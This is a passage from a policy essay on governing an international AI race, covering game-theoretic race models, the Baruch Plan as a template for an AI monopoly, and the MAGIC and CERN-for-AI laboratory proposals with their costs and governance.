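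Extra teams generally raise the danger, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

This result would be an argument against international bodies that test and compare frontier models if it held in general, but it depends heavily on the assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. If luck also plays a part, a small advantage is worth less, and rivals who learn that they are far apart may stop competing so hard. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy, which looks safer when teams choose once and never react. Real developers react all the time, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model two companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment. If new capabilities stay hidden until a company deploys them, the company can build a larger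 lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

The teams in Armstrong's model never regard a disaster as worse than a bitter rival's victory. In several newer models, a disaster can be much worse, which gives states a selfish reason for restraint.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country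 that accelerates against a rival that keeps to the normal pace therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 1.6. If c is below 1.6, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is higher, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, because a country whose rival is already accelerating incurs c whether or not it accelerates itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma. Both sides want restraint and need only be confident that the other will keep to it. An international organisation could help provide that confidence even if it never built an AI.

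Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they model evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If its rival races, it pauses only when that harm would exceed about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, a state will pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the loser could keep 30 per cent of the prize, the lower threshold would drop to about 0.8. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI might therefore encourage restraint as much as a warning about its dangers.

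*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much bleaker. In this 2025 model, a catastrophe harms both players equally, so it does not affect either one's decision about when to move, and danger does not deter racing. The two models disagree less than they seem to. Danger restrains a state only to the extent that its own restraint reduces the danger, and in the RAND model, too, the shared cost stops mattering once the rival has accelerated.

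The models also differ on how states that are behind would act. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races on, hoping to overtake. A counterweight that relied only on the leading state's restraint would be vulnerable in the second case.

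### A careful public laboratory among companies

The model most favourable to a new laboratory comes from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Adding companies speeds up development and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

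Yet they find that a cautious public entrant can sometimes help. If a company convincingly commits to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down as well, and a government-sponsored project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. This finding fits the fourth row of the table better than the third, where the careful newcomer merely joins two existing racers. The commitment also has to be believable, which it would not be if a laboratory's members could order it to speed up whenever they felt threatened.

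### The power of the winner

A state with a large lead in AI might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes, says that after a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

Others doubt that a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues cite arguments that spies would soon erase it and that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Open-weight models already trail the frontier by only months. But even a lead that short could matter greatly if AI were improving itself at the time. Belief in a decisive prize is also enough to drive a race, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

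Some people expect the race to have a winner and so want to make sure the right country wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". The case for a democratic lead is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Elections, courts and a free press can restrain a government, whereas a committee of states that includes dictatorships may answer to nobody. A country that is comfortably ahead can also take more care. Armstrong's model supports this point. With public information and e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one ahead by 0.2 chooses 0.2.

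A counterweight's aims of spreading capability and calming the race can conflict. A laboratory that helped lagging countries catch up would narrow the leader's margin, and Roussel and colleagues find racing most likely between states that are nearly level. A body that shared finished AI services, medical research or safety methods would avoid most of this problem, since it could spread the benefits without giving countries the means to compete at the frontier.

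The democratic case has two weaknesses. First, an American president answers to American voters, so accountability at home does little for a Kenyan or a Brazilian who depends on American AI. Second, a race may damage the accountability that is supposed to justify it. Katzke and Futerman list the three main risks of racing as war between great powers, loss of control, and the undermining of liberal democracy.

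Competition can also protect people from abuse. With several independent developers, a user who loses access to one can turn to another, and researchers at one company can expose what another hides. Merging every team into one would end the race but also remove this protection. The merged team gets a perfect score in Armstrong's model because the model includes the risk of accidents but not of tyranny. A stronger safety case for merging therefore makes it more important who controls the merged team.

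### Slow committees and shared secrets

An international body that takes years to found need not be slow once it is running. Slowness is the most common complaint about such bodies, and founding one can take a long time, as the Council of Europe's unratified AI convention shows, though WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty within a year, with one government pushing it. Once member states have agreed on a budget and a purpose, they can leave daily decisions to a director, so buying chips need not take years.

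How much delay matters depends on what the organisation does. A frontier laboratory would fall behind if its members argued for six months over each training run. A body that trains officials or publishes test methods could take that long without much harm. A body that polices a pause in development has a deadline, which Gan (2026) tries to calculate in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his example, if a secret breach can succeed in less than about seven months, the burden of deterring it outweighs the agreement's value. An inspectorate that needed a year to reach a finding would be too slow to be useful.

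Forethought suggests giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States, partly to keep the project from being slowed by bureaucracy. This would probably work, but only by making the project less international. The other countries would need to be sure that the few decisions they share are the important ones.

Joint work also carries risks unrelated to speed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that safety research may advance dangerous capabilities as a side effect, or help a rival more than oneself. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's networks could require that country to reveal how its networks are built. These objections apply to some projects far more than others, so they are a reason to choose subjects carefully rather than to avoid joint work. Sharing can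 even hold an agreement together. In a model called *The IAEA Solution*, after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

### Now or later

Governments may cooperate more readily once the danger is plain, and an institution designed today could be wrong for the AI of 2030. These are reasons to wait, but fear may take a long time to bring governments together. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing the American executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Later events point the other way. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the British and American institutes no longer have "safety" in their names.

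Gan's calculation gives a more concrete reason for haste. He imagines that the United States and China pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need fewer than six, because it would have more chips for a secret project. The agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower began with as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

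Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Many come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe without a pause at 75 per cent. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. If compute keeps growing and rivals draw level, checking becomes harder, so the people and methods for it need to be in place before anyone signs an agreement. This is a reason to start work on inspection and testing now. It is a much weaker guide to when to found a joint laboratory, which could start as another competitor in the race and remain one.

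### What the models leave out

These models all treat a country or a company as a single actor with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration also competes with the other party, on a four-year cycle, and may choose what wins an election over what serves the country. In the United States, companies also set much of the pace, and a president who wanted to slow them down would have to contend with Congress, the courts and the companies' lawyers.

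The models also rest on the assumption that the race has a finish line. RAND notes that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced model first, in which case the two countries are not competing for the same thing. A state may also gain by coming second and copying the leader. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, although one may see a serious danger where the other sees its rival's excuse to hold it back.

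None of the models contains an international organisation with members, a budget and a host government, and this is their most important limitation for judging a counterweight. In Armstrong's model, teams merge instantly and completely. A real joint laboratory would have American and Chinese staff with loyalties at home, and either government could keep a second, secret team. If both did, three teams would be racing instead of two.

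## An international authority with sole control: the Baruch Plan as a model

A joint AI laboratory would end the race only if no member kept a rival team of its own. American officials faced the same problem with the atomic bomb in 1946 and proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations as a solution. Hogarth wanted something "analogous" to the plan as a counterweight to AI nationalism.

Under the Baruch Plan model, states create one international body with the sole right to carry out dangerous development, and make that work illegal for everyone else, including themselves. Governments and private organisations can still do safer work. None of today's international AI bodies has the power to ban dangerous development in this way.

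### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, which asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives, from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the group's conclusions after about seven weeks' work.

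The consultants first tried to find a workable system of inspection, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Most of the steps towards a power reactor are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge a government's intentions. A single diffusion plant, a type of uranium enrichment factory, would need about 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind and not know what new types of factory to look for. As long as states ran dangerous plants, they would also suspect one another, and that suspicion would push them towards secret programmes.

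The plan would have taken the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority, under the UN and with staff from many countries, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. States and companies would keep medical uses, small research reactors and some power reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope to make it unfit for bombs. Because these safer reactors needed fuel from the dangerous ones, about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

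Ownership by the Authority would change what inspectors had to prove. If any state may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors must show that a mine has a military purpose, which is difficult. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is itself a violation, and finding one warns other countries long before there is a bomb. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to discover a prohibited operation than to detect the misuse of a permitted one.

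The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. It would therefore spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one state seized those on its soil, other states could seize those on theirs. The United States would give up its lead in steps. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The United States would disclose the design of the bomb last. The consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs.

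### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and his plan differed from theirs.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what this history can teach about AI, describes how Baruch changed the original report's proposals. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters. Soviet resources would be surveyed before the United States gave up anything comparable. Private industry would do much of the mining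 and refining that the consultants had reserved for the Authority. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than on immediate punishment.

Much of the argument was about the veto, but it mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, or go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed this out at the time, but Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly back down. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before negotiations began. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because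 the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and punish violators in their own courts, and the veto would remain. The United States could not accept disarming before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb, and the Soviet Union could not accept the first step in the American plan.

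### The vote and the failure

In December 1946 ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts that the Commission dissolved in 1952 and that five years later a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took up "partial measures" against the spread of nuclear weapons.

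Historians disagree about how sincere Baruch was. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one who thinks he designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, while the preface to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. The consultants, at least, seem to have believed in their report. But by mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for publicity.

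Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it, so better diplomacy would not have prevented it. It might have been avoided in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in 1945, the Soviet Union accepted junior status, or the two powers were equals in both conventional and nuclear arms. They also warn that this is a single case, more useful for understanding how governments reasoned than for predicting an outcome.

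Military aviation is a second case of a kind. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews Zaidi's history *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, which covers aviation as well as atomic energy. In the 1930s, British, American and French internationalists wanted to take military aircraft away from governments and have an international air force keep the peace. Many of their schemes amounted to their own country's squadrons under an international flag. A remnant of the idea survives in the UN Charter, under which states are to place forces at the Security Council's disposal by special agreement, but no state has ever concluded such an agreement. Governments accepted common rules for the civilian use of both aircraft and atomic energy but kept the weapons.

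### A scarce input that can be watched

The 1946 plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits occur in few places, so whoever controls the ore controls every later stage of production. AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers and fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

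Differences between AI and uranium weaken the Baruch Plan as a model. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, whereas AI chips are already used in offices and laboratories in many countries. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a compute limit that is strict today will be loose in a few years. The most important difference is that a trained model's weights can be copied to a disk and run on any sufficiently powerful computers, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so if a monopoly were founded now, nearly the best technology would already be available to everyone.

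Uranium was less scarce than the Americans believed. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade ore and could not exploit low-grade ore without a revolution in extraction. The Soviet test in 1949 surprised most American planners. Anyone who counts on a chip shortage to hold back a rival could make the same mistake.

### A line between dangerous and safe work

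A monopoly also needs a boundary between the activities it controls and those it leaves to nations. The consultants left many power reactors in national hands, partly because they relied on denaturing. Other scientists objected almost at once. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued twelve days after the report itself, announced that Groves had gathered Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Denaturing never worked as the consultants had hoped. But mining and enrichment would still have counted as dangerous, so the error would have enlarged the Authority's share of the work without making the idea of a boundary meaningless.

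AI has no step that corresponds to uranium enrichment. The training that teaches a model to find and repair faults in software also teaches it to find faults that an attacker could use, and developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after they release it. Most proposals therefore set their threshold by the size of the training run, which is easy to define and measure but reflects the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses.

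Barnard and colleagues expected their line to move and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. This would be much harder politically for AI than for atomic energy in 1946, when there was hardly an industry to object. As algorithms improved, an AI authority would have to keep lowering its limit, each time outlawing work that companies had done legally the year before.

### A leader willing to give up its lead

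The consultants made a good case that American generosity would give up only a temporary advantage, since other countries would change the situation profoundly within five to twenty years anyway. Many officials were not persuaded. Some called the bomb "the winning weapon" and expected the United States to be the only country that had it for many years. Groves would give it up only after there was an enforceable ban on war. Secrecy made clear thinking harder, since few people in Washington knew how small the arsenal was. A military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

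The argument from time is stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy in the 1940s, because the American lead is months rather than years, but the argument from value is weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major economic technology, while nobody in the 1940s knew what atomic energy would be worth. They add that nuclear weapons bring little further security once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious point at which it levels off. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima, so an American president would have to give up a profitable industry to avert a danger that many voters doubt.

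Chesterman saw no political appetite in 2025 for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The IAEA is the weaker body that governments accepted after rejecting an international monopoly over nuclear technology, so there was presumably even less appetite for a monopoly over AI.

### A rival willing to accept inspection

Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. They could have revealed the locations of his atomic plants to American bombers, and openness of any kind might have threatened his rule. He also had no reason to trust the body that would send them, since America and its allies dominated the UN. The physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American", and the plan included no good safeguard against this.

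Zaidi and Dafoe trace this obstacle to a more general one, that inspection thorough enough to reassure one country will expose the other to attack. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would probably find prying foreigners as obnoxious as anyone else would, so the problem was not only Soviet. Inspectors in an AI data centre might likewise see military work, trade secrets or the weights of an unreleased model, though some technical methods of checking would reveal less than a visit.

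Today's rivals do have some advantages. Washington and Beijing know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider the US-China relationship much less zero-sum. The two countries are also more evenly matched, which makes a balanced exchange of concessions easier to find but a race more dangerous if talks fail.

Cheating would probably be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. The consultants believed that nobody could hide the whole process from mine to bomb because it required so many large and unusual facilities. A forbidden training run, however, could take place in an ordinary data centre among thousands of lawful computing jobs.

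### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the fullest adaptation of the 1946 Baruch Plan to AI. It proposed a treaty organisation that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis considered AGI too contested a term to define precisely, and used compute to mark which AI development would be restricted.

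Under the treaty, members would forbid all other training runs above a limit, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform that many in about a month. The largest data centres now have hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so the limit would apply to many developers besides the leading few. Specialised systems, such as those for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue. National authorities would audit, but not ban, training runs between a lower threshold and the limit.

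Members would enforce the limit through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already record how much each customer uses. Members would also check on each other and refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. This is a large departure from the Baruch Plan, under which the Atomic Development Authority would have owned the mines. Under MAGIC, companies would keep the chips and have every right to use them, so inspectors would have to spot unlawful use. Barnard and colleagues had rejected relying on such inspection alone as hopeless. It is weaker still against a developer that owns its data centres, because no cloud company would be recording its use.

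Researchers at the laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. They would look for equally capable designs that were provably safe, and move slowly to more capable models only after finding them. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait. Nobody has yet proved a frontier model safe, so MAGIC might remain at its first stage for years. This delay would suit a government that feared AGI, but one that had joined for the economic benefits might leave.

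Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the site to be among the most secure on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, staff would know only their own part of the work, and leaking secrets could mean prison. They cite the Manhattan Project, which they say the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 despite a peak workforce of 130,000. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, passed information about the project to the Soviet Union, as Zaidi and Dafoe mention.

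The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, although being based in Singapore did not protect Manus. A single site also abandons a clever safeguard in the 1946 report, which would have spread the Authority's plants across many countries so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing one. A state that seized MAGIC's only site would control the whole project. The paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be closer to the 1946 design, but each additional site would be another place where a leak could occur.

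MAGIC's most attractive feature is that all members would share the benefits, even though few of their citizens would pass the security checks to work there. The first products would be scientific advances of the kind made possible by AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and these cost almost nothing to share. It is much less clear who would make decisions, because the paper sets out no voting rule and no way to remove the laboratory's leaders. This matters more for a monopoly than for any other kind of organisation, because anyone with a grievance has no competitor to turn to.

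Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as evidence that states can cooperate on this scale. The comparison supports a ban better than it supports a monopoly. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and governments did not have to create a single world factory to make them. The paper does not address political feasibility beyond suggesting that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them.

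### Hogarth's island

Hogarth had described much the same thing in his Financial Times essay of April 2023, as a thought experiment called the Island. Experts trying to build "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops by itself, would work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. It would be illegal for anyone else to try. Companies could sell a system "off-island" only once its makers had proved it safe. Narrow AI would be regulated more lightly, and he compared the difference to biology, where governments control experiments that make viruses more dangerous far more strictly than they control new medicines.

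Hogarth offered CERN, his model for reorganising the leading AI companies, as proof that an intergovernmental organisation can take the profit motive out of risky research. But CERN has no monopoly, since any country may build a particle accelerator, and it leads because few can afford one. Hogarth proposed both pooling the work and forbidding it elsewhere, and only the ban needs the consent of every capable state. He doesn't explain who would govern the Island, or what would happen if China declined to send its scientists there.

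He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest chips, before companies used them to train a much larger generation of models. Governments missed that deadline. He had half expected this, and wrote that it would probably take a catastrophe to make them act.

Some of those who cite the Baruch Plan now ask for less. Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, went on to lead the campaign group ControlAI. Its *Cold War to Code War* attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends AI agreements that make this politically easier. It also describes giving up such power as largely symbolic, which is hard to reconcile with the Baruch Plan, since in 1946 Moscow would have had to show foreigners where its uranium was. Signore Galilei, writing about superintelligence in June 2026, concludes that a single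 powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later history of nuclear weapons supports that view, because countries adopted partial measures but never created the monopoly, although those measures did not stop the arms race.

### Companies in the place of a government

Oddly, Hogarth suggested in 2018 that organisations like DeepMind and OpenAI should lead. In 1946 the American government could offer to hand over the bombs, the factories and the secrets because it owned them, and it could also pass laws and sign treaties. With AI, companies own most of what an authority would need, but governments have the power to make them give it up, so a modern Baruch Plan needs the consent of both.

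There is a case for beginning with the AI companies. Hogarth noted that they knew more about machine learning than any state, and Barnard and colleagues insisted that a controlling body must understand the technology at least as well as the people it controls. Scientists were among the strongest supporters of the 1946 report, and their standing helped it with the press and in government. The heads of AI laboratories could have a similar influence if they called for a monopoly and offered to put their own work under it. In his 2023 essay, Hogarth urged them to merge their efforts and quoted OpenAI's charter on the company's willingness to "merge and assist".

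But companies cannot enforce the monopoly themselves. Even if every leading laboratory joined, a newcomer could hire their staff, buy chips and continue the work, and only a government could stop it. An agreement among competitors to halt development might also break competition law. Chesterman adds that international organisations such as the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by private companies, and often strongly oppose it. A monopoly would also strengthen the suspicion that regulation mainly protects incumbents, because everyone else's work would be illegal.

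The report that Baruch revised suggests a more workable division of labour. Three of its five authors came from private companies and supplied technical and industrial knowledge for a plan that a government then proposed. AI companies could similarly work out which AI work the authority should control, what inspectors would need to see and how to transfer the work safely, while states negotiated the treaty. However, they would have a much larger conflict of interest. OpenAI would have to give up the work it was founded to do, whereas New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric could all have stayed in business under the Atomic Development Authority.

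## A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

Unlike a monopoly, a shared laboratory needs only the consent of the states that pay for it, so it could begin before the United States and China reach any agreement. Many people who want an international AI project therefore look to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model.

### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of the continent's best scientists were leaving for America. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that the founders wanted to master atomic science and knew that none of them could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone. The particle accelerators they needed to study what matter is made of cost more than any one country could afford.

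Under CERN's founding treaty, members contribute in proportion to their national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. But each member has one vote in the governing Council, which decides most questions by simple majority and needs two-thirds of all members to appoint a director-general. CERN must publish its results or make them generally available, and it may not do military work. The treaty also provides for legal immunities in the member states, including CERN's hosts, Switzerland and France.

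These rules support one another. Members have little reason to fight over results that everyone will get, and a laboratory that does no military work has less to keep secret. Equal votes prevent the largest contributors from controlling the laboratory, though the other members would surely listen if one that pays a fifth of the budget threatened to leave.

CERN's funding is also more secure than that of most public research, because members commit to at least seven years of it (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, *Building CERN for AI*, 2025). The United States made no such commitment to its own large accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN went on to build the Large Hadron Collider and discovered the Higgs boson with it in 2012.

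Hoos and Irgens add that each country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the Council, and that CERN takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. The claim about public money is no longer quite true, because in December 2025 private donors pledged about $1 billion towards CERN's proposed next collider.

### Four projects with one name

"CERN for AI" has no settled meaning. Wright observed in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that it was unclear whether proposals were meant to promote safety or capabilities. A comment on the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. These proposals and projects include at least four different things.

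1. **Shared compute.** Researchers from any university could apply for time on very large computers, much as physicists apply for time on an accelerator.
2. **Research for public purposes.** Scientists would use AI on problems that companies neglect because the profits are small, such as some diseases and climate research.
3. **Safety research.** Staff would study how to make advanced models reliable and hard to misuse.
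4. **Frontier models.** Members would jointly build models to rival those of the leading companies, and share the use of them.

Shared compute and public-interest research are cheap enough to start immediately, but they hardly affect the race between states. Safety research could make everyone's AI less dangerous if the leading developers adopted the results. A joint frontier laboratory would be one more competitor unless its members closed their own frontier laboratories.

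The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a plan to concentrate frontier training in one facility, as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, favours a civilian project in which many countries and companies pool their resources for everyone's benefit, though he is "not totally sure" that this is the right plan.

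### The Centre for Future Generations plan

The most detailed plan for a European frontier laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) sets out the laboratory's main features and cost, and Petropoulos and colleagues designed its governance. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already called for a body that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does.

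The laboratory's mission would be to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to beat American companies with the same methods, because those companies have years of confidential experience and will always have more chips. They would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems whose behaviour stays within mathematically proven limits. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of about one in ten. They would also reserve at least a quarter of compute and staff spending for fundamental research, so that short-term commercial work could not crowd it out.

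Even this kind of work needs a lot of hardware. Juijn and colleagues ask for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips, on at most five campuses. They reason that ideas have to be shown to work on large models, that good researchers go where the compute is, and that running several programmes at once takes more chips than running one. They recommend a budget of €30–35 billion over three years and calculate the cost at €31.5 billion.

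| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
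| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

The energy figure looks about €600 million too high on the stated assumptions, but this makes little difference to the total. The cost of replacing the chips matters more. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so the laboratory would soon need another large sum, whereas CERN still uses an accelerator that it switched on in 1959.

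The plan would cost roughly eight times as much per year as CERN, but far less than a single large technology company spends. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, about seven times the laboratory's annual budget. By the autumn its capital spending had reached about $35 billion a quarter, close to the laboratory's budget for all three years. Much of Microsoft's hardware serves paying customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research. But Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips so that the laboratory would be competitive by 2026, which is nearly over.

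Petropoulos and colleagues respond to this kind of defeatism with the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively modest resources. DeepSeek shows that a late entrant can get close to the frontier while spending much less than the leaders. It is weaker evidence that a late entrant can overtake them, which a joint laboratory would have to do to set the direction of the field.

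**Governance.** A board with one political representative per country would appoint the executive director and make the major strategic decisions. A country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested, and a Commission representative might break ties. Two boards of independent experts would advise, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. Companies could advise but not vote. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the director run daily business without interference, because they fear that governments would otherwise steer money to their own industries.

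**Membership.** The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive research and to products run in the cloud. Changes of strategy could require a large majority of both the founders and all members. The board could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology.

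The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a kind of public-private partnership under EU law. It is quicker to set up than a treaty organisation and can take money from companies. It also departs from CERN on three points that Hoos and Irgens consider essential: a treaty, purely public funding and independence from the Commission. Weighted voting, another departure from CERN, would favour Germany and France.

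### Spreading AI or making it safe

The Brussels plan tries to use one institution both to distribute advanced AI and to make it trustworthy. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues assigned these tasks to separate bodies. The group included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would be a partnership of governments and companies that gave poorly served countries access to advanced AI. It could build models or buy access to them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that a neutral coalition with strong AI could ease an AI race, since falling behind a rival would matter less to a state that could rely on the coalition.

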